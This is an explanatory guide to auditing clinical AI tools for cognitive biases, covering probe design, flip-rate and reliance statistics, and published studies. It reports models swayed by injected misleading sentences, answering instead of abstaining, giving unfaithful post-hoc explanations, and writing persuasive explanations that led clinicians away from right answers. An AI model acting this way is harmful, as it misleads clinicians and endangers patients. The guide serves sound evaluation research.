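An audit can test whether a model's reasoning shows a bias, or whether its explanation would trigger one in the clinician who reads it. People easily confuse the two because both kinds of bias have the same names. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, for example, confirmation bias means a model favours findings that fit its diagnosis and ignores those that don't. In Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, it means a clinician accepts an AI output uncritically because it agrees with their intuition.

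A model can reason with a bias without misleading the reader, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a patient with epilepsy collapses, and the electrocardiogram shows complete heart block, a failure of the heart's electrical signalling that can itself cause a collapse. A model that answers "seizure, given the history of epilepsy" has anchored on the history, but most doctors who had seen the electrocardiogram would spot the mistake. Another model might weigh the evidence well but describe an unlikely danger so vividly that the reader overreacts to it.

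The names of the biases also don't identify the causes of the errors. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) attributes these errors in models to statistical patterns in their training data, not to human psychology. In an audit, "anchoring" therefore means only that the answer depends on the order of the facts when it shouldn't.

### Probes for six biases

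A paired probe is two versions of one case that differ only in a feature that should not change the answer. Testing for some biases requires the opposite, a contrast pair, where the difference should change the answer. An audit needs both, because a tool that ignored almost everything about the patient would pass every paired probe.

| Bias | What it looks like in an explanation | Two versions of the case | Result that counts as failure |
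|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The explanation builds on the first fact and plays down later ones, as in the epilepsy example | Paired probe: the history of epilepsy comes first or last | The diagnosis changes with the order |
| Premature closure | The explanation gives a firm diagnosis and doesn't mention what is missing | Contrast pair: the full case, and the case without its decisive finding | The tool stays just as firm and doesn't ask for the finding |
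| Confirmation bias | The explanation cites stomach pain and vomiting for gastritis but omits the pain spreading to the left arm | Paired probe: with or without a remark that a relative suspects gastritis | The diagnosis moves to gastritis, or the arm pain drops out of the explanation |
| Framing | The explanation gives only survival or only mortality | Paired probe: "90% survive" or "10% die" | The recommendation changes |
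| Neglect of base rates | The explanation argues for breast cancer in a young woman with a mobile lump, without saying that a benign lump is far more common | Contrast pair: the same findings where the disease is rare and where it is common | The stated probability hardly moves |
| Vivid recent cases | The explanation appeals to a memorable patient or a dramatic disease | Paired probe: with or without a sentence about a recent patient who had a rare disease | The diagnosis moves towards the rare disease |

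The epilepsy, gastritis and breast-lump examples come from *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*. For the last row, the evaluator should choose a non-infectious disease, because a recent case of an infectious disease such as measles makes another case more likely, and a doctor would be right to take that into account.

The evaluator can calculate the right answer for base rates. Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a disease and gives a false alarm in 9% of those who don't. In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, 10 out of 1,000 patients have it, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive, so a positive result means a 9% chance of disease (9 out of 98). In a clinic where 20% have it, the same result means a 71% chance. A tool that reports about 90% in both clinics is giving the test's detection rate instead of the patient's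 risk.

*CogBias* (2026) cites research in which both people and language models neglected base rates less when given counts of patients instead of percentages. An evaluator can test for this effect by presenting the same rates in both formats.

### Running the audit

An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Collect cases that resemble the questions the hospital's clinicians ask, remove identifying details, and have clinicians agree on the best answer to each.
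2. Write the two versions, and have two clinicians confirm that the difference should not change the answer (or, for a contrast pair, that it should).
3. Put each version to the tool more than once, in a new conversation each time, and record the date and the version of the tool.
4. Sort the recommendations into categories chosen in advance, such as "treat", "don't treat" and "find out more", without looking at which version produced them.
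5. Count the changes between versions and the changes between identical runs.
6. Read the explanations in every case where the recommendation changed.

The clinicians' check in step 2 is still needed when a model writes the second version, because the model may leave out clinical facts. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase exam questions. One question described a newborn with a small jaw and a cleft palate, but in the printed extract, the paraphrase that changed a model's diagnosis mentions only "distinct facial features". The model may have changed its answer because of the missing facts, which would make the pair useless as a test of wording.

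### Calculating the flip rate

The flip rate is the share of paired probes on which the recommendation changes. Suppose an evaluator gives a tool 200 cases, each worded once with survival figures and once with mortality figures, and the recommendation changes in 30:

flip rate = 30 / 200 = 15%

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a recommendation can change even when the question doesn't. The evaluator therefore runs each case twice with identical wording and finds that the recommendation changes in 12 of the 200 cases, or 6%. About 9 percentage points of the flip rate are due to the change in wording, and the other 6 would have appeared without it.

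With 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval around those 9 points runs from about 3 to 15, if we treat the two rates as independent. The evaluator can be fairly sure that the wording matters, but not of how large the effect is. Halving the width of the interval would take about 800 cases.

The 9 points can also hide two quite different problems. Suppose the tool can only recommend treatment or no treatment, and recommends treatment with probability p under one wording and q under the other. The chance that two runs disagree is:

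- **Different wordings:** p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- **Same wording, averaged over the two:** p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves (p − q)², so an excess of 9 points means that the squared difference in probability averages 0.09. The wording could be completely reversing the recommendation in 18 of the 200 cases and having no effect in the rest, or it could be shifting the probability of treatment by 30 points in every case, since 0.3² is also 0.09. Running each version ten times would show which is happening. The formula also shows that the evaluator should rerun both wordings, not just one.

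The direction of the changes also matters, because random variation alone would produce roughly equal numbers in each direction. If 24 of the 30 changes go from treatment under the survival wording to no treatment under the mortality wording, the mortality wording is discouraging treatment.

The evaluator should decide before the test how large an excess is acceptable. The limit should be stricter where a wrong decision could do more harm.

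### What bias tests have found in models

In *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) built BiasMedQA, the best-known test of this kind, from 1,273 US medical licensing questions. They added a sentence to each question that pointed to a wrong answer, with a different version for each of seven biases. For recency bias, they told the model that it had recently diagnosed a similar patient with the wrong answer. For false consensus, they told it that most of its colleagues believed the wrong answer. GPT-4 was right 72.7% of the time without these sentences and lost 5.1 percentage points on average with them. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, lost 20.1 points.

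All seven sentences suggest a wrong answer, so BiasMedQA largely measures how easily a suggestion sways a model, whichever bias the sentence is meant to represent. The sentence for frequency bias says that doctors usually give this diagnosis in such cases, which would be relevant evidence if it were true. A fairer test would also use the same sentences to suggest the right answer, as the earlier tests of clinicians' challenges did.

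*HALF* (2025) reran BiasMedQA on newer models. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 92.5% of the time and lost only 1.9 points on average. DeepSeek V3 lost 25.1 points to the frequency sentence and 19.9 to false consensus. GPT-4.1 lost 9.8 points to a sentence saying the hospital had used the wrong answer for ten years, while Claude 4 lost 3.0. These differences are a good reason to report each bias separately instead of averaging them.

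o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, but reasoning may not explain its resistance. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared two open models with versions of them that reason. The reasoning versions were more accurate overall but not consistently less biased, and the reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B was more vulnerable to the frequency and recency sentences.

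A test on radiology questions produced much larger losses. According to RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave ten models 400 questions with four options each.

| Prompt | Text questions answered correctly | Questions with images answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| Misleading but prominent fact (anchoring) | 80.4% | 19.9% |
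| Hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| Confident, expert-sounding statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |

On the image questions, the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the misleading prompts were steering them to wrong answers. Telling the models to identify and disregard misleading cues recovered 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions, well short of the accuracy they had lost.

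*Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested for this bias by removing the correct option from 250 exam questions and telling five models that they could abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose an option 55% to 81% of the time, with GPT-5.4 at 64% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 81%. A prompt that encouraged caution lowered the average rate from about 70% to 48%.

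Like Tahermazandarani's altered exam questions, these still contained all their clinical facts, so they are a weak test of whether a model notices missing information. Handler also ran a better test of this, using medical conversations in which physicians had judged that the model needed more context. The models gave guidance prematurely in 73% to 96% of cases when nothing in the question suggested danger, compared with 5% to 36% when the question was urgent. An audit for premature closure should therefore include plenty of cases that look harmless.

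*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The models had to request test results over three rounds and give a diagnosis in each. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last. Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully right in the third round.

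Braitsch and colleagues call this anchoring. But a model that lacks the knowledge to solve a case will also be wrong both at the start and at the end. The third round also required a more exact diagnosis, and about half the diagnoses that were right in the first round were not exact enough by the third, mostly because the models did not add molecular detail. Presenting the same results in a different order would help distinguish anchoring from a lack of knowledge.

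The study also suggests that an evaluator can't rely on reading explanations one at a time. In 1,008 samples of written reasoning, Braitsch and colleagues found biases or other errors in only 89 (8.8%), and 91% of the samples met a published standard for high-quality clinical reasoning. They write in the abstract that these quality scores were "decorrelated" from accuracy, but their results show a positive correlation of 0.56 across 17 models, so models whose reasoning scored higher tended to be more accurate.

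### Reasoning errors and departures from guidelines

*Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) linked biased reasoning to bad advice. The researchers developed a list of nine types of error from 600 GPT-4 responses to questions about breast and pancreatic cancer notes, then applied the list to 822 responses about 24 patients with prostate cancer.

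GPT-4 made an error in 23.1% of its interpretations and a reasoning error in 19.7%. Clinicians also judged whether each of 487 treatment and testing recommendations followed the US guidelines for prostate cancer and how it might affect the patient. Recommendations with reasoning errors departed from the guidelines more often and received worse scores for their likely effect. Confirmation bias, anchoring and omission were especially common among the potentially harmful recommendations.

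The method partly produces this association. The labellers looked for the first step that departed from valid clinical reasoning, and a recommendation that breaks a guideline usually contains such a step. The study is therefore better evidence about which kinds of error accompany harmful advice than about whether biased reasoning causes it.

The labels are also broader than their names suggest. An answer is scored for confirmation bias if the model failed to check that its information was appropriate for the answer, which can happen without the model favouring any diagnosis. The anchoring label is closer to the usual meaning, since it applies when a wrong step came from emphasising a single piece of information. A paired probe could test whether anchoring caused an error. If GPT-4's recommendation broke the guideline in the original note but followed it when one early detail was moved to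 the end, anchoring would be the likely reason.

Kenaston and colleagues tested only GPT-4, now an old model, so the rates of 23.1% and 19.7% are weak evidence about current tools, but the scoring questions are easier to reuse.

### Whether the explanation would trigger a bias in its reader

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered licensing-exam questions, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5% over 939 decisions. On average across the models, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of decisions. The rate ranged from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small open model.

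The model's own answer was correct in 19 of these harmful reversals, more than half of the total judging by the published rates. One participant had correctly judged that earwax needed no treatment in a patient who heard well, then switched after reading that it "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain. An audit that scored only the model's answers would miss such cases.

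The experiment doesn't establish how much of the harm came from wording. Participants most often said they changed their answer because they regarded the AI as an expert source, and an answer with no explanation could have had the same effect. The experiment didn't test that. It also didn't have anyone reconsider a question without being shown an analysis, so some of the 19 changes may have been second thoughts.

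Cheng and colleagues also developed a cheaper test that uses simulated readers. They broke an analysis of each question into single claims in neutral language, and each model then wrote up the same claims in its own style. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, read each write-up twice, once with instructions to follow the rules of probability and once with instructions to show common human biases. If the two simulated readers choose different answers, the text might mislead a biased person.

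When the claims were identical, the readers disagreed on 1.1% of questions for GPT-5.1 and 14.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When GPT-5.1 chose its own content, disagreement rose to 9.9%. This suggests that a large model's choice of what to include may mislead readers more than its style does, which fits the earlier evidence on selective citation. But DeepSeek-V3.1 only imitates a biased person, and some of the disagreement may be the same random variation that affects the flip rate. An evaluator could use simulated readers to find suspicious explanations, then show those to clinicians.

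### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A faithful explanation names the considerations that produced the answer. An evaluator can test this by removing or changing a finding that the explanation cites. If an explanation attributes a heart attack diagnosis to a raised troponin, changing the troponin to a normal value should lower the tool's confidence in that diagnosis.

Bolla and colleagues ran the removal test on 150 licensing-exam questions with six models. Each model answered a question and cited up to five clinical concepts as its key factors. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked it again. The share of cited concepts whose removal changed the answer averaged 23.3%. It was 21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones, and the researchers conclude that correct answers often have less faithful reasons. They suspect that the models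 take shortcuts on familiar questions and add plausible reasons afterwards.

The same result could come from perfectly faithful explanations. Suppose a diagnosis starts with odds of 1 to 9, and each of five findings triples them:

| Findings left in the case | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 27 | 96% |
| Four | 9 | 90% |
| Three | 3 | 75% |
| Two | 1 | 50% |
| One | 1/3 | 25% |

All five findings matter, but removing any one of them leaves the probability of the diagnosis at 90%, so the answer doesn't change and the explanation scores zero. In a harder case, with starting odds of 1 to 6 and only two such findings, the probability is 60% with both and 33% with either one alone. Each removal changes the answer, so the explanation gets a perfect score. Correct answers tend to come from cases with plenty of evidence, so we would expect their explanations to score lower even if every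 explanation were faithful. Bolla and colleagues found lower scores on easier questions, as both this account and the shortcut theory predict. They acknowledge that removing one term can leave redundant clues in place.

Random variation may also inflate the scores, and the paper mentions no correction for it. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured how often a model gave the same answer. The last column below shows the remainder.

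| Model | Removals that changed the answer | Repeat runs that gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 33% | 8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% |

If the removal test used the same settings, OpenBioLLM would have scored about as well with nothing deleted. In one worked example, the researchers count "DiGeorge Syndrome" as a concept that caused GPT-4o-mini's answer, although the term does not appear in the question as printed. Models also varied more on questions where they scored higher, so some of the gap between correct and incorrect answers is probably noise.

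Bolla's results therefore show that single deletions rarely change an answer, but they don't show that correct answers have less faithful reasons. Removing all the cited findings together would be a better test. In the five-finding example, this would lower the probability to 10%, whereas a model that had used a shortcut would keep its answer. For comparison, the evaluator should also delete the same number of uncited findings, and record changes in probability as well as in the answer.

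Bolla and colleagues also report that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. The low overlap may be due more to the measure than to differences between the models. When a single model was asked the same question repeatedly, its responses shared only about 3% to 14% of their concepts, perhaps because the measure treats "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as different concepts.

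The same paired probes also test whether explanations are faithful. If mortality wording reliably makes a tool recommend against surgery, an explanation that cites only the patient's age and lung function leaves out something that affected the recommendation.

### Who should score the explanations

A computer can compare "treat" with "don't treat", but someone has to judge whether an explanation omits contrary evidence or stops too early. Two people should do this independently, and the evaluator should report how far they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

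κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians each flag 20% of explanations as biased and agree on 90% of them. They would agree on 68% by chance alone (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. In Kenaston's study, kappa was between 0.85 and 0.89 for the error labels, and 0.81 or higher for the clinicians' ratings of guideline agreement and likely effect. These high values show that two people can apply the scoring questions consistently, but not that "confirmation bias" is the right name for what they found.

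Evaluators often use another language model as the judge because clinicians' time is expensive. Kenaston and colleagues tested three models in this role. With step-by-step classification, the models matched the human label on only 25% to 35% of the responses that contained errors. When the researchers asked about each type of error separately, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the human label on 44% of these responses and correctly identified 92% of the sound ones.

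Suppose a judge with those rates scores 1,000 explanations, of which 200 contain an error. It labels 88 of the 200 correctly and wrongly flags 64 of the 800 sound ones. It therefore misses or mislabels the other 112 errors, more than half, and about 42% of the 152 labels are false alarms. It may still have flagged some of those 112 errors with the wrong label, so this judge might be more useful for finding errors than for naming them.

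Newer models may be better judges, but evaluators have to check this for each task. Braitsch and colleagues checked their judge against a single haematologist. Handler and colleagues report strong agreement between judge models. This is weaker evidence than agreement with clinicians, because models can miss the same errors.

A hospital could have a model screen every explanation and have two clinicians score all the cases where the recommendation changed, plus a random sample of the rest. The hospital would use that sample to estimate how many errors the model misses. The clinicians should not know which version of the case they are reading or what the model decided.

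## Measures that show whether a tool resists persuasive error

An audit can find explanations that look likely to mislead, but only clinicians' decisions show whether they do. Trials usually summarise those decisions as average accuracy with and without the tool, which can hide persuasive error. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* contrasts two mammography studies published a week apart in *Radiology* in July 2026. In one, radiologists found far fewer cancers when the AI had missed them. In the other, AI support raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate towards that of breast specialists. Both results could be true of the same tool, because the first result covers only cases the tool missed and the second averages those with cases it got right.

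### Two tools with the same average accuracy

In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 decisions, clinicians answer alone, see the tool's answer and explanation, and then answer again. The clinician's first answer and the tool's answer are both right in 600 cases. Only the tool is right in 250, only the clinician is right in 100, and both give the same wrong answer in 50. The clinicians alone are therefore right 70% of the time, and the tool alone is right 85% of the time.

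Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for the 350 cases where the clinician and the tool disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the clinician's mistakes that right advice corrects:

RAIR = cases where the clinician switched to the tool's right answer / cases where the clinician was wrong and the tool right

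Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right answers that survive wrong advice:

RSR = cases where the clinician kept the right answer / cases where the clinician was right and the tool wrong

The harmful reversal rate puts the damage in proportion to all the work a clinician does:

harmful reversal rate = cases where the clinician dropped a right answer for the tool's wrong one / all decisions

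Suppose the trial compares two tools that are right and wrong in the same cases but give different explanations, and that clinicians keep their answer whenever the tool's answer matches theirs.

| Result | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 60% | 80% |
| Mistakes corrected | 150 of 250 | 200 of 250 |
| RSR | 80% | 30% |
| Right answers kept | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Harmful reversals | 20 (2% of decisions) | 70 (7% of decisions) |
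| Right final answers | 600 + 150 + 80 = 830 | 600 + 200 + 30 = 830 |

Both tools raise accuracy from 70.0% to 83.0%, but tool B causes three and a half times as many harmful reversals.

Measures of how often people follow advice would not reveal the problem either. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists RAIR and RSR alongside the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements where the user moves to the system's answer. The switch fraction is 49% for tool A and 77% for tool B, and a vendor could present the higher figure as a sign of trust. It is more useful to subtract the rate at which clinicians switch to wrong advice from the rate at which they switch to right advice. The difference is 40 points for tool A (60% against 20%) and 10 points for tool B (80% against 70%), so tool B's users hardly distinguish right advice from wrong.

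Each tool leaves 170 wrong final decisions, and it makes no difference to a patient whether the doctor kept a wrong diagnosis or dropped a right one. Which tool is better for patients therefore depends on which errors do more harm. Suppose an ordinary error counts as one unit of harm, but an error in the 100 cases that only the clinician gets right counts as four, because the tool tends to miss dangerous conditions such as a torn aorta. The errors then add up to 230 units of harm for tool A (20 × 4 + 150) and 380 for tool B (70 × 4 + 100). But if the tool is good at catching dangerous diseases that clinicians miss, the errors that count as four might instead be those in the 250 cases that only the tool gets right. The totals would then be 620 for tool A (20 + 150 × 4) and 470 for tool B (70 + 100 × 4).

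Tool B is also riskier if its advice gets worse, as it might when a hospital uses it on a new group of patients. Suppose the clinicians are still right 70% of the time, but the tool's accuracy falls to 65%. Out of 1,000 cases, the clinician and the tool are both right in 500, only the tool is right in 150, and only the clinician is right in 200. If RAIR and RSR stay the same, clinicians are right 75% of the time with tool A but 68% with tool B, which is below the 70% they reach alone.

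Neither tool helps its users do better than the tool would by itself. Schemmer and colleagues show that this requires clinicians to rescue more right answers from wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice:

RSR × cases only the clinician gets right > (1 − RAIR) × cases only the tool gets right

The two sides are 80 and 100 for tool A, and 30 and 50 for tool B. With an RSR of 80%, RAIR would have to exceed 68%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that people often fail to distinguish right advice from wrong when deciding whether to follow it, and that adding explanations has rarely produced the expected benefit.

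### What the explanation adds

A low RSR shows that clinicians give way to wrong advice, but they might have done the same with a bare answer. To find the explanation's share, researchers have to compare the two:

added harm = accuracy on wrong advice with the explanation − accuracy on wrong advice without it

A negative result means that the explanation did harm, and the result for Khanna's medical students was −4.9 points. If tool B's RSR in the invented trial were 50% with answers alone, clinicians would be right in 50 of the 150 cases with wrong advice (33.3%), compared with 30 (20.0%) when they also see explanations. The difference would be −13.3 points, and the explanations would account for 20 of the 70 harmful reversals. Accuracy doesn't change when a clinician switches from one wrong answer to another, so researchers should also count how often clinicians accept the tool's wrong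 answer in each condition.

Confidence needs its own measure:

change in confidence = average of (confidence after advice − confidence before it), over decisions whose final answer is wrong

Measuring the change in clinicians' confidence covers the 50 cases where the clinician and the tool make the same mistake. RAIR and RSR leave those cases out, because nobody can tell whether a clinician who gives the same answer throughout relied on the tool. The tool's agreement could still remove a doubt that would have led the clinician to order another test. Researchers should report clinicians who kept a wrong answer separately from those who switched to one, because a clinician who switches is rating two different diagnoses. They also need to measure the change when the tool gives answers without explanations, to see how much of it comes from the explanation.

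Schemmer and colleagues measured the change in confidence across all answers, right and wrong together, so their result can't show whether any gain was justified. They write that confidence rose more with explanations, but in their table it rose by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale with explanations and by 0.19 without them.

The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues does show why both reliance measures matter. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right half the time. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR went from 71.9% to 69.5%, which was not a significant change. The test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in RSR of roughly −10 to +5 points, so RSR could have fallen by as much as RAIR rose. Schemmer and colleagues' conclusion that people were not simply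 relying on the AI more, because RSR would then have fallen significantly, is therefore too strong.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found clearer evidence of this trade-off. Explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on highlighted features, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 to 3.8 points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

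### A trial that isolates the explanation

To isolate persuasive error, a trial has to vary the correctness of the advice independently of the explanation. Some clinicians would see a bare answer, some the tool's usual explanation, and some an explanation that also gives the findings against the answer. Each version would accompany right advice in some cases and wrong advice in others. Researchers need the bare answers to separate persuasive error from ordinary automation bias, and they need the cases with right advice to tell whether a harmful explanation also has benefits. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of this design, in which radiologists saw correct and incorrect suggestions with no, partial or extensive explanatory information.

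A test should present the same cases with right advice to some clinicians and wrong advice to others, so that case difficulty can't explain a difference in their performance. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, with 20 radiology residents and 15 written breast-imaging cases. Each case had one version with a suitable estimate of cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate, and no resident saw both. The residents chose the right management in 84.0% of cases with suitable estimates and 67.3% with misleading ones. But they never answered without AI, so we can't calculate an RSR from the study or tell how much of the gap was help from suitable estimates and how much was harm from misleading ones.

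Wrong advice that researchers invent may not resemble a tool's real mistakes. In Dusunceli Atman's study, the misleading estimates differed from the suitable ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, so some may have been easy to spot. It would be better to test with wrong answers the tool has actually given, along with their original explanations. Researchers could obtain right answers to the same cases by running the tool again or asking it to explain the correct diagnosis.

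Recording an unaided answer before the advice shows whether the clinician had already chosen the tool's wrong answer, which rules out coincidental agreement. However, Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may reduce overreliance or anchor people to their own answer, and they call the resulting figures an approximation of real behaviour. A trial could check for this by giving an extra group the advice straight away. If that group accepted wrong answers more often, RSR would overstate how well clinicians resist wrong advice when they consult the tool before forming a view.

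The share of wrong advice should be close to what clinicians would meet in practice, so that the result doesn't depend on unusually frequent errors. Clinicians also need time to get used to the tool. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists two such limitations of the eye-tracking study that found the fall in cancer detection: it included few cases where the AI correctly found nothing, and its radiologists had little experience of working with AI. Sánchez warns that results from simulated advice, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, don't carry over directly to a tool in use.

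Weighting outcomes by clinical harm keeps many trivial corrections from cancelling out a few dangerous reversals. Clinicians should score the harm of each possible wrong decision before the trial starts, so nobody can choose weights that favour the tool. They should score what happens to the patient, which can differ from whether the label is right. In Dusunceli Atman's study, misleading estimates lowered early-stage residents' accuracy by 18.6 points when they graded the findings and by 32.0 points when they chose what to do next.

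The direction of the error also matters. When the AI's risk estimate was misleading, the early-stage residents' rate of correct management fell from 92.0% to 48.0% for cancers and from 76.0% to 48.0% for benign findings. A misleading estimate can delay treatment for a patient with cancer, whereas for a patient with a benign finding it is more likely to lead to an unnecessary procedure. A simple average does not distinguish between these harms. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on mammography, recommends considering the effect of missed cancers on readers when setting the software's alert threshold.

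### How many decisions the trial needs

A good tool is seldom wrong when the clinician is right, so the cases that determine RSR are rare. The number of such cases needed to estimate a percentage p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Measuring an RSR near 65% with a margin of 5 points requires 350 cases. In the CORA study, only 48 of 736 decisions (6.5%) counted toward RSR. At that rate, 350 cases would require almost 5,400 decisions, or about 336 physicians answering 16 questions each. The study had 46 physicians, and its 95% confidence interval for RSR ran from 51.0% to 78.4%.

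The calculation assumes that every decision is independent, but a physician who gives way once is probably more likely to do so again. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of cases by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of relevant cases from each clinician, and ρ (rho) measures, from 0 to 1, how similar one clinician's decisions are to each other. If each clinician contributes ten such cases and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The trial then needs 665 cases, or over 10,000 decisions.

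Reusing the same question causes a similar problem. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' main statistical model accounted for repeated answers by each resident, but not for the fact that all 20 residents judged the same 15 cases.

Comparing advice with and without explanations takes even more cases. A trial needs about 370 relevant cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in RSR from 65% to 55%. At the CORA rate, that means over 11,000 decisions in total. Detecting a fall from 65% to 60% would take about 45,000 decisions, before any allowance for repeated answers.

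Researchers can reduce the number of decisions they need by including more wrong advice, but this makes the trial less realistic. If the tool were wrong in 30% of cases and clinicians were initially right in 70% of those, researchers would need fewer than 1,700 decisions to get 350 relevant cases. One compromise is to run a large part with frequent errors, which gives a precise estimate of RSR, and a smaller part with a realistic error rate. If clinicians resist wrong advice much less often in the realistic part, the estimate from the large part is too favourable.

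### Cognitive safety in breast imaging

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues (2026) treated clinicians' susceptibility to wrong advice as a separate outcome in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*. They call the broader goal "cognitive safety". According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, they argue that cognitive safety may matter as much as the algorithm's accuracy, because standard measures such as sensitivity and reading time don't capture how AI changes a radiologist's judgement.

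Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI recommendations, and then with recommendations and heat maps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category on a scale like BI-RADS. This gave 60 altered recommendations per radiologist, or 360 in total, in each AI session. Half of these appeared before the radiologist made their own decision, and half appeared afterwards.

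| When the altered advice appeared | Biased decisions without heat maps | Biased decisions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

This is evidence that an explanation can protect clinicians from wrong advice. The rates in the two rows are almost the same, which suggests that committing to an answer first gives little protection by itself. The two least experienced readers benefited most. When the advice came first, their rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%.

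The size of the benefit is uncertain. The raw counts for advice shown first give an odds ratio of about 0.38, but the reported adjusted estimate is 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). Applying the adjusted estimate to the original 36.1% would give a rate of about 24% with heat maps, rather than the observed 17.8%. Readers also saw the heat maps in the last session, so some of the improvement could be due to practice or to having noticed that the AI was often slightly wrong.

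The heat maps may also have had an unusual advantage because the researchers altered the AI's recommendation. A heat map that still reflected the model's original reading would have been evidence against the altered advice. A language model's reasons usually fit its diagnosis even when the diagnosis is wrong, so the study provides little evidence about whether written explanations would protect clinicians.

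The rates differ slightly from RSR because the 180 readings include some in which the radiologist would have been wrong anyway. Radiologists reading without AI were right in 86.2% of the unaltered cases. If their first answers to the altered cases were equally accurate, about 155 of the 180 readings could have led to a harmful reversal. RSR would then be about 61% without heat maps (61 reversals) and about 80% with them (31 reversals).

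Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge that the study took place at one centre, that half the cases were malignant, and that a 30% error rate is far higher than a working system would have. Radiologists who expect so much cancer probably read differently than they would in screening, where it is rare. AuntMinnieEurope describes the findings as showing that wrong advice can bias readers and that the bias can be reduced, not as estimating how often this happens in screening.

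### Objections to the measures

RSR depends on which cases the tool gets wrong, so fixing some of a tool's errors can lower its RSR. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 cases that clinicians get right at first. Sixty of its errors are obvious, and clinicians resist 57 of them. The other 40 are subtle, and clinicians resist 20. The tool's RSR is 77%, with 23 harmful reversals. If the developer then fixes every obvious error, RSR falls to 50%, even though harmful reversals fall to 20. Researchers should therefore compare explanations using the same set of wrong answers, and report the harmful reversal rate alongside RSR.

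A tool can also score well by being unconvincing. If clinicians ignored every answer, RSR would be 100%, with no harmful reversals and no rise in confidence, but RAIR would be zero and the tool would be useless. A developer could move towards this result by attaching the same warning to every answer, so RSR means little without RAIR. The difference between how often clinicians switch to right advice and to wrong advice would also reveal the problem, because it would be zero.

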